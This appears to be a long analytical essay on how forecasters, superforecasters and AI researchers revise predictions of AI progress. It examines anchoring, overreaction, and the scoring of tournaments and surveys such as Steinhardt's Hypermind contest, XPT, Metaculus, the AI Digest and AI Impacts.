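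Augenblick and colleagues found a similar pattern in more than 5 million sports bets and 4 million prices of stock-index options. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and a day's news usually revealed little. They moved too little as the outcome approached. If AI forecasts follow this pattern, estimates of when human-level AI will arrive should swing too widely, while estimates of what a model due next month can do should change too little.

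People may have overreacted to weak evidence when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, in this case by expecting slower progress. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, Zvi Mowshowitz blamed the disappointment largely on hype and on the name, which had led people to expect a great leap. He thought forecasts of very fast progress should be lowered somewhat, but that many people were overreacting to a model that was on METR's existing trend. In *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, he complained that Washington was rapidly concluding that AI would not improve much more. METR's later estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was about twice its estimate for GPT-5. Mowshowitz is only one commentator describing other people's opinions, but his account shows that updating only after each release doesn't always push forecasts upward.

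### Anchoring on the latest figure

Anchoring is the tendency to start from whatever number is at hand and adjust it too little. In a 1974 demonstration, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel of fortune and asked people what percentage of United Nations countries were African. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65, although the wheel obviously had nothing to do with the question.

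The natural anchor for an AI forecaster is the latest system's score, which, unlike the wheel, is relevant. Call it L, let T be the value that the trend implies for the target date, and let a be the fraction of the distance that the forecaster adjusts:

forecast = L + a × (T − L)

In the earlier example, the time horizon doubles every six months from 1 hour to 16. A forecaster who knows about the trend but adjusts only halfway (a = 0.5) starts with a forecast of 1 + 0.5 × 15 = 8.5 hours. As new systems reach 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, the forecast rises to 9, 10, 12 and 16. A forecaster with a = 0 is the no-change forecaster, and with a = 1 the forecast starts at 16 hours and stays there.

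Anchoring fits the timing better than conservatism does, because the anchor moves only when someone measures a new system. If a release lands exactly on the trend, an anchored forecaster still raises the forecast by 1 − a times the improvement over the previous system, while a conservative forecaster who expected that result has no reason to raise it much. A researcher could distinguish the two explanations by asking people what score they expect from the next system, then checking whether their long-range forecasts rise even when the score matches what they expected.

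The anchoring explanation is still borrowed from other fields, and the evidence for it in AI is mostly anecdotal. Lammers and colleagues found that making intermediate guesses raised people's forecasts of COVID-19 cases, which fits anchoring because each guess gives the next one a higher starting point. People can also anchor on the size of the last jump rather than on the latest score. In *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, a self-described non-technical writer recalls expecting GPT-5 to improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, an anchor that made the forecast too high.

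### Accepting a claim and feeling it

Carlsmith writes that when he began to work on AI risk, the arguments convinced him, but at a gut level he still expected life to go on as normal. He had trouble even picturing the danger. When he asked someone at the Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked, how to imagine AI killing people, they answered "whirling knives".

One of his examples is talking to an AI. He had used Siri, Apple's voice assistant, and it hadn't impressed him. Then he spoke to a somewhat smarter system that replied in a very human-sounding voice, and his sense of what AI could be shifted. He had never imagined having such a conversation, even though it had always been obvious that people would be able to talk to a sufficiently intelligent machine.

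His other example is the idea that we might be living in a computer simulation. In 2022, a friend remarked that intelligent agents on Earth would soon be living in simulations, and Carlsmith did not doubt it. In April 2023, researchers published a paper in which 25 AI characters lived in a small simulated town and hosted a Valentine's Day party. When he saw a picture from the paper, he felt more inclined to believe he was in a simulation. Yet a year earlier he would have said that such a paper was very likely to appear. If he had thought it 95% likely, seeing it could have raised his probability of living in a simulation by at most about a twentieth of its earlier value.

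Carlsmith distinguishes this from ordinary surprise, in which a person's expectation was wrong and should be corrected. In his examples, he had the right expectation but had failed to use it. He recommends looking for such cases in advance. For instance, people who expect AI systems to one day have charming human faces and argue skilfully that they are conscious should decide now how much that would prove.

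Seeing a system up close can also make people react less than they expected to. Carlsmith suggests that people imagine future AI as part of a strange and dramatic world. When a new ability arrives and their daily lives are the same as before, they conclude that it can't be what they were afraid of. He also thinks people get used to new abilities quickly.

This is one man's account of his own mind. If he is typical, using a system should change people's views in a way that reading about it does not. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports a randomised experiment with 1,041 working-age British adults that came close to testing this. Direct exposure to generative AI didn't make participants feel more at risk, and it made them more positive about the technology. This is evidence against a general rule that contact with AI alarms people. But the experiment measured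 participants' sense of their own risk rather than their forecasts, and by 2024 chatbots were no longer new to many of them.

People can also change their minds in response to an argument, without a new system appearing. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a poll of about 90 people at a lecture at Harvard. Their estimates of the risk from AI rose during the event, and the median answer afterwards was between 60% and 80%. The share who strongly agreed that the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. These people had chosen to attend, and most were already concerned. They answered the second time right after the event, so the change may not have lasted.

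Whether an advance impresses people may also depend on whether they can notice it. The forum post *The biggest fallout from GPT-5’s botched launch* asks why ChatGPT alarmed the public in 2022 while the later reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arguably did not. Its author guesses that anyone could see that ChatGPT was new, but that people need to know about AI or a scientific field to appreciate a reasoning model. If so, public opinion would depend more on how visible an advance is than on how large it is.

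### Surveys before and after ChatGPT

Several surveys included similar questions before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In the most detailed, *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) questioned 1,232 American adults in late 2021 and a new sample of 1,169 in spring 2023.

| Question | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI may be harmful to me personally | 50.7% agree | 58.7% agree |
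| AI may be harmful to people in the USA | 64.5% agree | 70.4% agree |
| AI may be harmful to future generations | 69.2% agree | 74.7% agree |
| How far current AI thinks analytically (0–100) | 62.7 | 67.1 |

All four changes are statistically significant, but none is large, considering that ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared between the two surveys. The share of people who thought some existing AI was sentient (able to have good and bad experiences) didn't change significantly, and was 19% in 2023. People did expect sentient AI sooner than before, with a median estimate of five years, but Anthis and colleagues had reworded that question and advise caution about the result.

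Other surveys found a similar pattern. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* compares international Ipsos polls from 2022 and 2023. The share of people who said AI products made them nervous rose by 13 percentage points to 52%, while the share who expected AI to change their lives dramatically within three to five years rose by only 6 points. *Attitudes Toward Artificial General Intelligence* (Jones and Skiena, 2024) found that Americans agreed more in 2023 than in 2021 that building AGI was possible, and agreed less that anyone should build it.

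Opinion shifted between the surveys, a period that included a major release, but the surveys can't establish that the release caused the shift. In the same period, a Google engineer claimed that the company's chatbot was sentient, and well-known researchers and executives called for a six-month pause in the development of advanced AI. Because there was only one survey before these events and one after, nobody can tell whether opinion jumped in a particular week or drifted for a year and a half. Most of the questions were also about feelings and attitudes, and a person can become more nervous about AI without changing any forecast, by paying more attention to a risk they already accepted.

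### When a machine can do it, it no longer counts

Some people avoid updating altogether by changing what counts as evidence. They treat a task as a sign of real intelligence until a machine does it, then decide it required only calculation or pattern-matching. Carlsmith sums up the attitude as "it's not real AI if you can actually do it", though he suspects it is fading.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will pass a certain test next year. They would put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 30% if it passes and 5% if it fails, so their estimate today should be 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5% = 15%. If they dismiss the test after AI passes it, they stay at 15%, but they still drop to 5% if AI fails. Their average revision is then 0.6 × (−10) = −6 percentage points, when it should be zero. A forecaster who keeps doing this will never raise their estimate, however many tests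 AI passes.

It is sometimes right to dismiss a test after a machine has passed it. Before computers played chess well, it was reasonable to think that beating the best players would take something like general intelligence. The programs that did it could do little else, so their success was weaker evidence than people had expected. A forecaster has reason to discount a test after learning that the machine passed it with narrow abilities, but not if it used the general abilities the test was meant to detect.

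The closest experiments on this question concern beliefs about human nature rather than forecasts. In one, Stanford GSB reports, about 800 people read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about trees, then rated how essential 20 traits were to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to traits that people think AI lacks, such as personality and morality. Santoro and Monin, who published this and several similar experiments in 2023, call the result the "AI effect".

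The study supports only part of this explanation. Readers of the AI article didn't downgrade logic, memory or language, the traits they thought AI shared. If people stopped valuing an ability once machines had it, those ratings should have fallen. Participants also rated what makes someone human rather than what counts as intelligence, and none made a forecast before and after a machine passed a test.

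### Good reasons to wait

People may wait for a release because they don't trust what companies say beforehand. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds that a forthcoming model can do a week-long programming job unaided. The company is 95% likely to announce this ability if the model has it, and 40% likely to exaggerate and announce it if the model doesn't. After the announcement, the forecaster's probability should be 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.40), or about 70%. If independent users then report a success after the release, and that report is nine times as likely if the claim is true, the probability rises to 96%. The announcement multiplied the odds by about 2.4 and the release multiplied them by 9, so it is roughly right to respond mainly to releases. But distrust of companies is a poor reason to ignore independent measurements, which provide most of the evidence for a steady trend.

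Rethinking a forecast also takes time, so someone who forecasts AI as a small part of their job can't do it after each new test result. A major release is a convenient occasion to do it. When a reader asked Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research whether he had overreacted to GPT-5, he answered that the update was mostly not about GPT-5 and that the release had only prompted him to write up how his views had changed that year. To someone who saw only the date, he would have looked like a person who updates after each release.

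Much of the evidence may simply arrive with releases. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, updated 2026), Andrews and Farboodi examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They checked how forecasts on the website Metaculus changed in the weeks around each date. The forecasts were of when a single AI system would pass a demanding set of tests, including a Turing test and tasks for a robot. The median forecast moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around 13.

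If these forecasters had been projecting from the latest system and finding each new one better than expected, nearly all the moves should have been towards earlier dates. A fair coin would give 17 or more heads in 30 tosses about 29% of the time. The count is weak evidence either way, because it ignores the size of each move and the weeks around different releases overlap. The result also depends on the question. Andrews and Farboodi found signs that on other questions, such as whether human-level AI would exist before 2040, even the 13 disappointing releases were good news on average.

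Distrust, lack of time and new evidence can all explain why people revise their forecasts mostly around releases. None of them explains why the revisions keep going in the same direction, since a forecaster who checks only twice a year can still allow for the progress expected in between.

Some people evidently change their minds before a release. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell around the 30 release dates, at some maturities by more than a tenth of a percentage point, and that the fall began before the models came out. They point out that outsiders sometimes get early access, as METR did with GPT-4.5 a week before its release. It is less clear what investors had concluded, because in the simplest theory people who expect AI to make them much richer save less, which should have raised yields. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren,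 2025) found that yields did rise around releases of open models, which anyone can download, and fell only around releases of closed ones.

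## How forecasts of AI progress have scored

Forecasters who project from present systems should see most results come in above their medians. Several organisations have collected forecasts of AI progress on fixed questions since 2019, and enough of the deadlines have passed to check this. In most of these exercises, forecasters assign probabilities across a range of possible results. The percentile of the actual result is the share of the probability that a forecaster placed below it. Over many questions, a well-calibrated forecaster's results are spread evenly across the percentiles. If the results cluster near the top, the forecasts were too low.

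### Tests of mathematics and knowledge

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group started a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (high-school competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
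| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to cause mistakes) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. If the four questions were unrelated, well-calibrated forecasters would miss two or more of them about one time in nineteen. On the altered images, AI did slightly worse than predicted.

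The forecasters had thought a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely, according to Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter on AI. Their 12.7% forecast missed by so much partly because Google released Minerva, which scored 50.3%, on the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7%, so if the deadline had been a day earlier, the forecast would have been too high. Timing doesn't explain the miss for the following year, when the forecasters had predicted 21% and the record reached 69.6%.

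These forecasts of MATH scores rose by more each year, from 6.9% at the start to 12.7%, 21%, 31% and then 52% in 2025. Constant growth of 66% a year would have produced nearly the same figures, while a linear projection from the first step of 5.8 points would have reached only 30% in 2025. Steinhardt found 52% hard to believe. By 2025, AI systems were scoring above 97% on a 500-problem subset of MATH, so even a forecast of close to exponential growth was far too low.

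Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, also underestimated progress on MATH. Steinhardt paid the group about $2,500 to forecast the best score in 2026, and its members gave roughly a one-in-four chance that the record would be above 50% by then. The record passed 50% in 2022. The Hypermind forecasters perhaps didn't try very hard, since the prize money came to about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could enter. Samotsvety's members could enter any range they liked.

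*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress in Steinhardt's contests. The first-year evidence about the experts is thin, consisting mainly of Steinhardt's published surprise at the 2021 forecasts and his impression that most of his colleagues expected even less progress.

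Steinhardt (2023) explains in *AI forecasting two years in* that this impression came from informal hallway conversations. For the second year, he registered his own forecasts. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* describes how his research group spent an hour in July 2022 looking up information, then making, discussing and revising forecasts. A year later, the MATH record was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU record was 86.4%, at the 66th. The combined forecast on Metaculus did slightly better. So at least some people could forecast these two benchmarks a year ahead, soon after a very large surprise.

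The Hypermind forecasters were again far too low on MMLU, although their MATH forecast was good. In July 2022 their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%. Steinhardt said publicly that this seemed too low, because he calculated that combining the methods of two existing systems would already give 74.2%. Hypermind's final forecasts came a month later, and the result was still far above their range. Of all the forecasts in the contests, these MMLU forecasts came closest to assuming that AI would not improve. One participant suspected that the platform's display of the current record had pulled poorly informed forecasters towards that number. This would be anchoring, but nobody has tested the explanation.

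Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself first, then AI experts, then superforecasters, and the Hypermind group last. He based the ranking on two questions and was judging his own forecasts. The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts came from another tournament that asked about 2024 rather than 2023, so he had to compare them with newer forecasts instead of results.

### A wider tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 specialists and superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to Rose Hadshar, they worked through four stages, revising their forecasts in teams and writing down their reasons, with prizes for good explanations. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants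 had assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

QuALITY is another language-model benchmark, and the olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for school students. Both groups underestimated progress on all four questions, and superforecasters were further off on each one. Events with a probability of 8.6% happen about once in twelve attempts, so the olympiad result by itself would be only weak evidence against the specialists.

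The MATH forecasts include a clear case of revising after a release. In the tournament's opening stage, superforecasters put their 95th percentile for 2024 at 55%, barely above what Minerva had just scored. Steinhardt thinks this was because they had not foreseen Minerva, and suggests the specialists may have done better simply because they heard about it in time. By the final stage, in October, superforecasters had raised their forecasts considerably but still gave the eventual result less than a 10% chance. Either conservatism or projecting from the new record in small steps would explain why they revised too little.

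However, both superforecasters and specialists expected too much of climate technology. The median superforecaster thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median specialist thought $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and specialists expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. These forecasters clearly didn't assume that every technology would stay as it was. The specialists were more optimistic than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better results on AI may therefore reflect general optimism about technology as well as knowledge of the subject, though different specialists answered the questions in each field.

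Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual participants didn't beat simple rules that predicted no change or continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's answers greatly improved accuracy. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, and none that they beat the trend rule.

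This result makes the no-change rule look better than it is for AI. The institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. It is hard to beat a forecast of no change on such questions. The rule would have done very badly on MATH, where scores had risen from 7% to 50% in a single release and kept rising. The overall result comes partly from questions about subjects such as nuclear weapons and carbon capture, which behave differently from AI, so it is not a good reason to expect AI to stay as it is.

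Some of the lowest AI forecasts cannot be scored yet. According to Planned Obsolescence, superforecasters and specialists both expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost about $100–180 million, which the newsletter considered a massive underestimate. Hadshar calculates in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* that their answers implied growth in training spending of roughly 6–11% a year for superforecasters and 6–20% for specialists, compared with 34–91% in Epoch AI's model.

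### Forecasts that were too high

The largest set of resolved questions shows no general tendency to underestimate AI progress. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts from Metaculus on 111 questions, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away. By June 2023, 69 had clear answers. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined the percentile of the forecast at which each result fell, with higher percentiles meaning faster progress on every question. Overall, the percentiles were consistent with the even spread expected from an unbiased forecaster.

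Metaculus forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. They may also have slightly overestimated economic measures such as the value of technology companies, though that difference could easily be chance. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so forecasts that are unbiased overall can still be biased on particular subjects.

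Prieto doubts that some of the other questions measure AI progress. Several concerned the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the fastest had none of the chips used for AI. The number of papers that appear in six months may depend on conference deadlines. If these questions are poor measures, the overestimates on them do little to offset the underestimates on benchmarks. The overestimates are still evidence against the idea that forecasters habitually underestimate growth, because that habit should affect their forecasts for papers and chips too.

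The forecasts were also not very accurate, whether they expected too much progress or too little. About 70% of them beat a forecast that treats every value in the permitted range as equally likely. Even a good forecast will sometimes lose to that baseline, and a perfect forecast of the sum of two dice would beat it on only two throws in three. But the average score was well below the usual standard on Metaculus. When forecasters expected too much progress, they tended to be far off, with the result more often below their 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. Forecasts were no better on questions with more forecasters or nearer deadlines.

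Forecasters on earlier Metaculus questions tended to be slightly too optimistic about the pace of AI progress. A July 2021 analysis, which Prieto cites, covered 64 resolved AI questions. For 41 of them, forecasters estimated the probability that some development would happen by a given date. Their probabilities implied that about 17 of these developments would happen, but only 11 did. If the probabilities were accurate and the questions unrelated, a result that low would occur about one time in forty. On 16 numerical questions, progress was faster than predicted eight times and slower eight times. Only two results fell in the middle half of the predicted range, so the forecasters were overconfident in both directions. Most of these questions resolved before the large advances in language models, so they don't show how well people have forecast since.

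Experts' predictions of particular achievements were similarly mixed. Planned Obsolescence found that the AI researchers in AI Impacts' 2016 survey were reasonably accurate overall, but they overestimated progress in game-playing and robotics and underestimated it in language and programming. The researchers surveyed in mid-2022 did worse. They thought AI was years away from writing a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT could do it within months.

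### One year ahead, for 2025

By the end of 2024, forecasters had much more experience of surprising progress. The AI Digest invited its readers to make forecasts for 2025, and 421 people did. Epoch AI reports the median forecasts.

| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
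| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the code the AI starts with and 1 is a level set by human experts. The median forecaster expected large gains on every benchmark, was almost exactly right on two and guessed too high on a third. Epoch AI also called the OSWorld forecast fairly close, but the best known score at the time was 66.3%. A later correction to 72.6% means the forecast missed by more than 12 points.

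OpenAI's o3 made the task easier. Its results came out around the time the survey opened, and the organisers added them to the reference figures several weeks later. By then the best FrontierMath score was 24%, so forecasters who saw it had to predict a rise of about 17 points rather than 39. Some of the apparent foresight on that question may have come from knowing about a model that OpenAI had already announced.

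Of the seven results in the table, five were above the median forecast and two below. Chance alone would put five or more above the median about 23% of the time. Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers its models pose, giving a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three, which is again on the high side of what respondents expected but could easily be due to chance.

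The forecasters underestimated revenue most. Part of the error came from the starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, and revenue grew about 4.8-fold. Revenue reflects the use of AI rather than its capability, and critics such as Acemoglu expect use to change slowly. The forecasters also expected public concern about technology to rise much more than it did, so they didn't underestimate all of AI's effects.

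The respondents had unusual views. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. If people this convinced of rapid progress were about right on benchmarks, people with ordinary expectations would probably have guessed too low. But respondents who expected such machines by 2030 made no more accurate forecasts than those who expected them later.

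### Forecasts that results overtook within weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year survey of AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, with members of the public for comparison. Unlike the AI Digest's readers, the panellists didn't come from the audience of a newsletter about AI progress, and their benchmark forecasts have looked less accurate than the readers'.

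In late 2025, panellists predicted the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert forecast 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure within weeks of the survey closing, as the Forecasting Research Institute reports in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

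The miss looks less dramatic when counted in problems, since the set contained only 15, as a reader of the report pointed out. When the survey opened, each of the four best models had solved one, and together they had solved three different ones. The median forecast for 2026 amounted to two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, a model that solves five could have a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%. Still, panellists were predicting the record, which can easily jump on a small set. They should have allowed for that, but their median forecast of five solved problems five years later left little room for it.

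This forecast is also close to linear projection. It starts at about 7% (one problem in 15), rises by 7 points in the first year, and then rises by under 5 points a year until 2030. Superforecasters disagreed widely with each other, and a quarter of them expected at least 60% by 2030.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panellists predicted the longest 80% time horizon METR would report by the end of the year, when the longest so far was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still running, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

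That one result accounted for most or all of the growth that people had expected by December. But the jump from 1.5 hours to 3.1 in eighteen days reflects when METR published its measurements, not how fast AI improved. The forecasts may still turn out close if no later system does much better before the question closes at the end of December 2026, though the public's median is already too low because a record can't fall. METR's growing difficulty in measuring long tasks may also affect the final figure. Individual forecasters underestimated this measure too. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, forecast the 2026 50% horizon in January of that year, and her forecast already looked too low by early March, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

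The experts' forecast for December was close to what METR's original published trend would have predicted, not a linear projection from a low base. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months, which is that trend's long-run rate.

Their forecasts for later years were much lower than that trend. Panellists' median dates for reaching an 80% horizon of eight hours were 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. If the horizon kept doubling every seven months from 1.5 hours, it would reach eight hours in September 2027. If it kept growing by the amount experts expected between April and December 2026, about 1.9 hours every eight months, it would do so in September 2028. The superforecasters' date therefore matches linear growth, and the experts' date is later still.

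So the panel seems to have followed an exponential trend for eight months and then expected it to flatten sharply. The median on each question may reflect different people, so this needn't describe any one forecaster's reasoning. Expecting a slowdown is legitimate, and nobody can score that forecast yet. But if the trend continues, this pattern would lead to repeated upward revisions, because each year's forecast would be reasonable for the months just ahead and too low after that.

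### Forecasters' written reasons

Few of the published explanations describe adding equal steps. For AI companies' revenue in 2025, most forecasters who gave a growth rate multiplied by two or three. They were extrapolating the trend at a constant growth rate, and their forecasts failed because growth sped up. Some forecasters of SWE-bench Verified used the S-shaped curve. They argued that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part, but their predictions, near the benchmark's practical ceiling of around 90%, were too high.

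The AI Digest's respondents were furthest below the result on the Cybench benchmark. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations they had left and found that some people hadn't extrapolated at all, but had said the tasks were hard and chosen a number. Others misjudged companies' behaviour rather than AI. They expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, because skill at breaking into computers might bring unwelcome scrutiny.

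The closest example of a written no-change forecast is in the 2022 tournament's answers about training costs. Some teams argued that the most expensive training runs had cost around $10 million for several years, so there was little growth to continue. Others accepted that costs were rising but thought the rise couldn't last, or expected a shortage of training data to keep models small. Only the first group based its forecast on the future resembling the present. The other teams gave reasons to expect a trend to change, and they may have reasoned carefully even if they were wrong.

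Teams in the same tournament also disagreed about what past errors implied. Some took the poor record of earlier predictions as a reason to doubt that advanced AI would come soon. Others pointed out that recent progress had been faster than predicted. One participant cited the first year of Steinhardt's contest, when the actual result was 50% and the forecast was 13%, as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". This participant learned from the direction of earlier errors, which someone who updates only after each release fails to do.

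Steinhardt based his own second-year MATH forecast more on possible improvements than on a trend line. He thought a better way of choosing among a system's many answers might add 8 points, or as many as 25. More mathematical training data might add 5, and better prompting 3 to 5. Altogether, he could easily imagine a gain of 14 points. Afterwards he estimated that the actual gain of about 18 points came mostly from a larger and better-trained model, and from training it to write out its solutions step by step. He had forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more data as well, but other improvements he had listed made up for what he had missed.

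Forecasters' written reasons are limited evidence of how they thought. Most people in the AI Digest survey gave none, and many of the 33 who explained their revenue forecasts said only that they were continuing earlier trends, without saying which. People can also guess a number first and find reasons later. The explanations do show that linear projection doesn't describe how the group thought in general, but those who wrote nothing may still have habitually used it.

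### How many separate surprises there were

Steinhardt's contests and the 2022 tournament both suggest that forecasters expected too little progress, but the two results are largely not independent. Both included forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores, which rose on both benchmarks because developers built larger language models and trained them better.

Statisticians can express the problem as an effective number of questions. If k forecasts all have the same correlation ρ between their errors, their average is only as informative as the average of

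k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

unrelated forecasts. With 20 questions and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to about 1.9. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces 20 questions to about 7. Nobody has measured the correlation for these forecasts, but Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey tend to rise together, perhaps because they reflect the same underlying ability.

The correlation greatly affects what can be concluded from the four AI questions in the 2022 tournament. Suppose each percentage in that table is the probability the group had given to a result at least that good. For sound forecasters, these percentages should average about 50% over many questions. If the four questions were unrelated, sound forecasters would average as low as the superforecasters' 9.7% only about once in 1,000 times, and as low as the specialists' 24.6% about once in 25. If all four depended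 entirely on one underlying advance, they would count as a single question, and the chances would be about 1 in 10 and 1 in 4. The actual chances lie between these two cases, so the results are fairly strong evidence against the superforecasters but only weak evidence against the specialists.

The choice of benchmarks also affects how forecasts score. People write forecasting questions about well-known tests that AI hasn't yet mastered, and developers work hardest on those same tests. Some companies have staff whose job is to raise the score on SWE-bench Verified. On older Metaculus questions about obscure tests, results sometimes fell short because nobody had tried to do well on them. Forecasters who underestimated scores on popular benchmarks therefore misjudged progress where developers concentrate their effort, which is weaker evidence that they misjudged AI progress in general. The miss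 still counts against them, because they knew which benchmarks they were predicting and could have allowed for that effort.

Selection can also happen after people have made their forecasts. A question about when something will happen gets an answer only when the event occurs, so early events are counted first while late ones are still open. In the 2021 analysis of Metaculus, six of the seven answered questions of this kind were about events that had happened earlier than predicted, which by itself suggests that forecasters were too cautious. Including the open questions suggested the opposite. Forecasters had given five of the events at least a 75% chance of having happened by the time of the analysis, and only two had.

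## Whether experts' revisions keep running the same way

A forecast can't be scored until its deadline, but asking the same question twice shows which way opinion has moved in the meantime. If forecasters find each new system better than expected and then project from it using the same method, their answers should keep moving towards faster progress. The best evidence would come from asking the same people the same questions many times. The closest available evidence is a series of surveys with mostly new respondents each time, two groups that answered twice, and the running forecast on Metaculus.

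### Four surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares the first three rounds. AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do everything better and more cheaply than human workers, with one question about every task and another about every occupation.

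| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| 50% chance for every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance for every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

The forecast date for every task barely moved in the six years that included GPT-2 and GPT-3, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. People who wait for a release that everyone notices would revise their forecasts much like this. But the date for every occupation first moved 28 years later, then 48 years earlier, so the researchers didn't always revise in the same direction.

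The one-year change is too small to mean anything. AI Impacts first gave the 2022 survey's date as 2059 in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), so two analyses of the same survey differ by as much as the two surveys do. Analysts get a date by fitting a curve to each person's answers and then combining the curves, and both steps require judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* The 13-year change is much better supported. Grace and colleagues checked it among respondents who had seen the same version of the question, and found that such a difference would arise by chance about once in 10,000 times.

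The 13-year shift in one year looks less extreme as a change in probability. In 2022, the combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2060. A straight line between those points gives about 33% by 2047, the year by which the 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance. The probability for that year therefore rose by a factor of about 1.5. Under the limit on how far a probability can rise, a sound forecaster's chance of a rise that large could be as high as two in three.

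That limit applies to one person's beliefs, but mostly different people answered each survey. *Through a Glass Darkly* (Alexander, 2023) reports that only 45 of the roughly 740 respondents in 2022 had also taken part in 2016. The 2023 survey also drew on six conferences and journals instead of two, although Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the added venues held similar opinions. Newcomers to a fast-growing field might expect faster progress than existing researchers do, which would move the average even if nobody changed their mind. Self-selection is a smaller worry because AI Impacts paid respondents and concealed the topic in its invitations. In 2023, 15% of the people it contacted took part.

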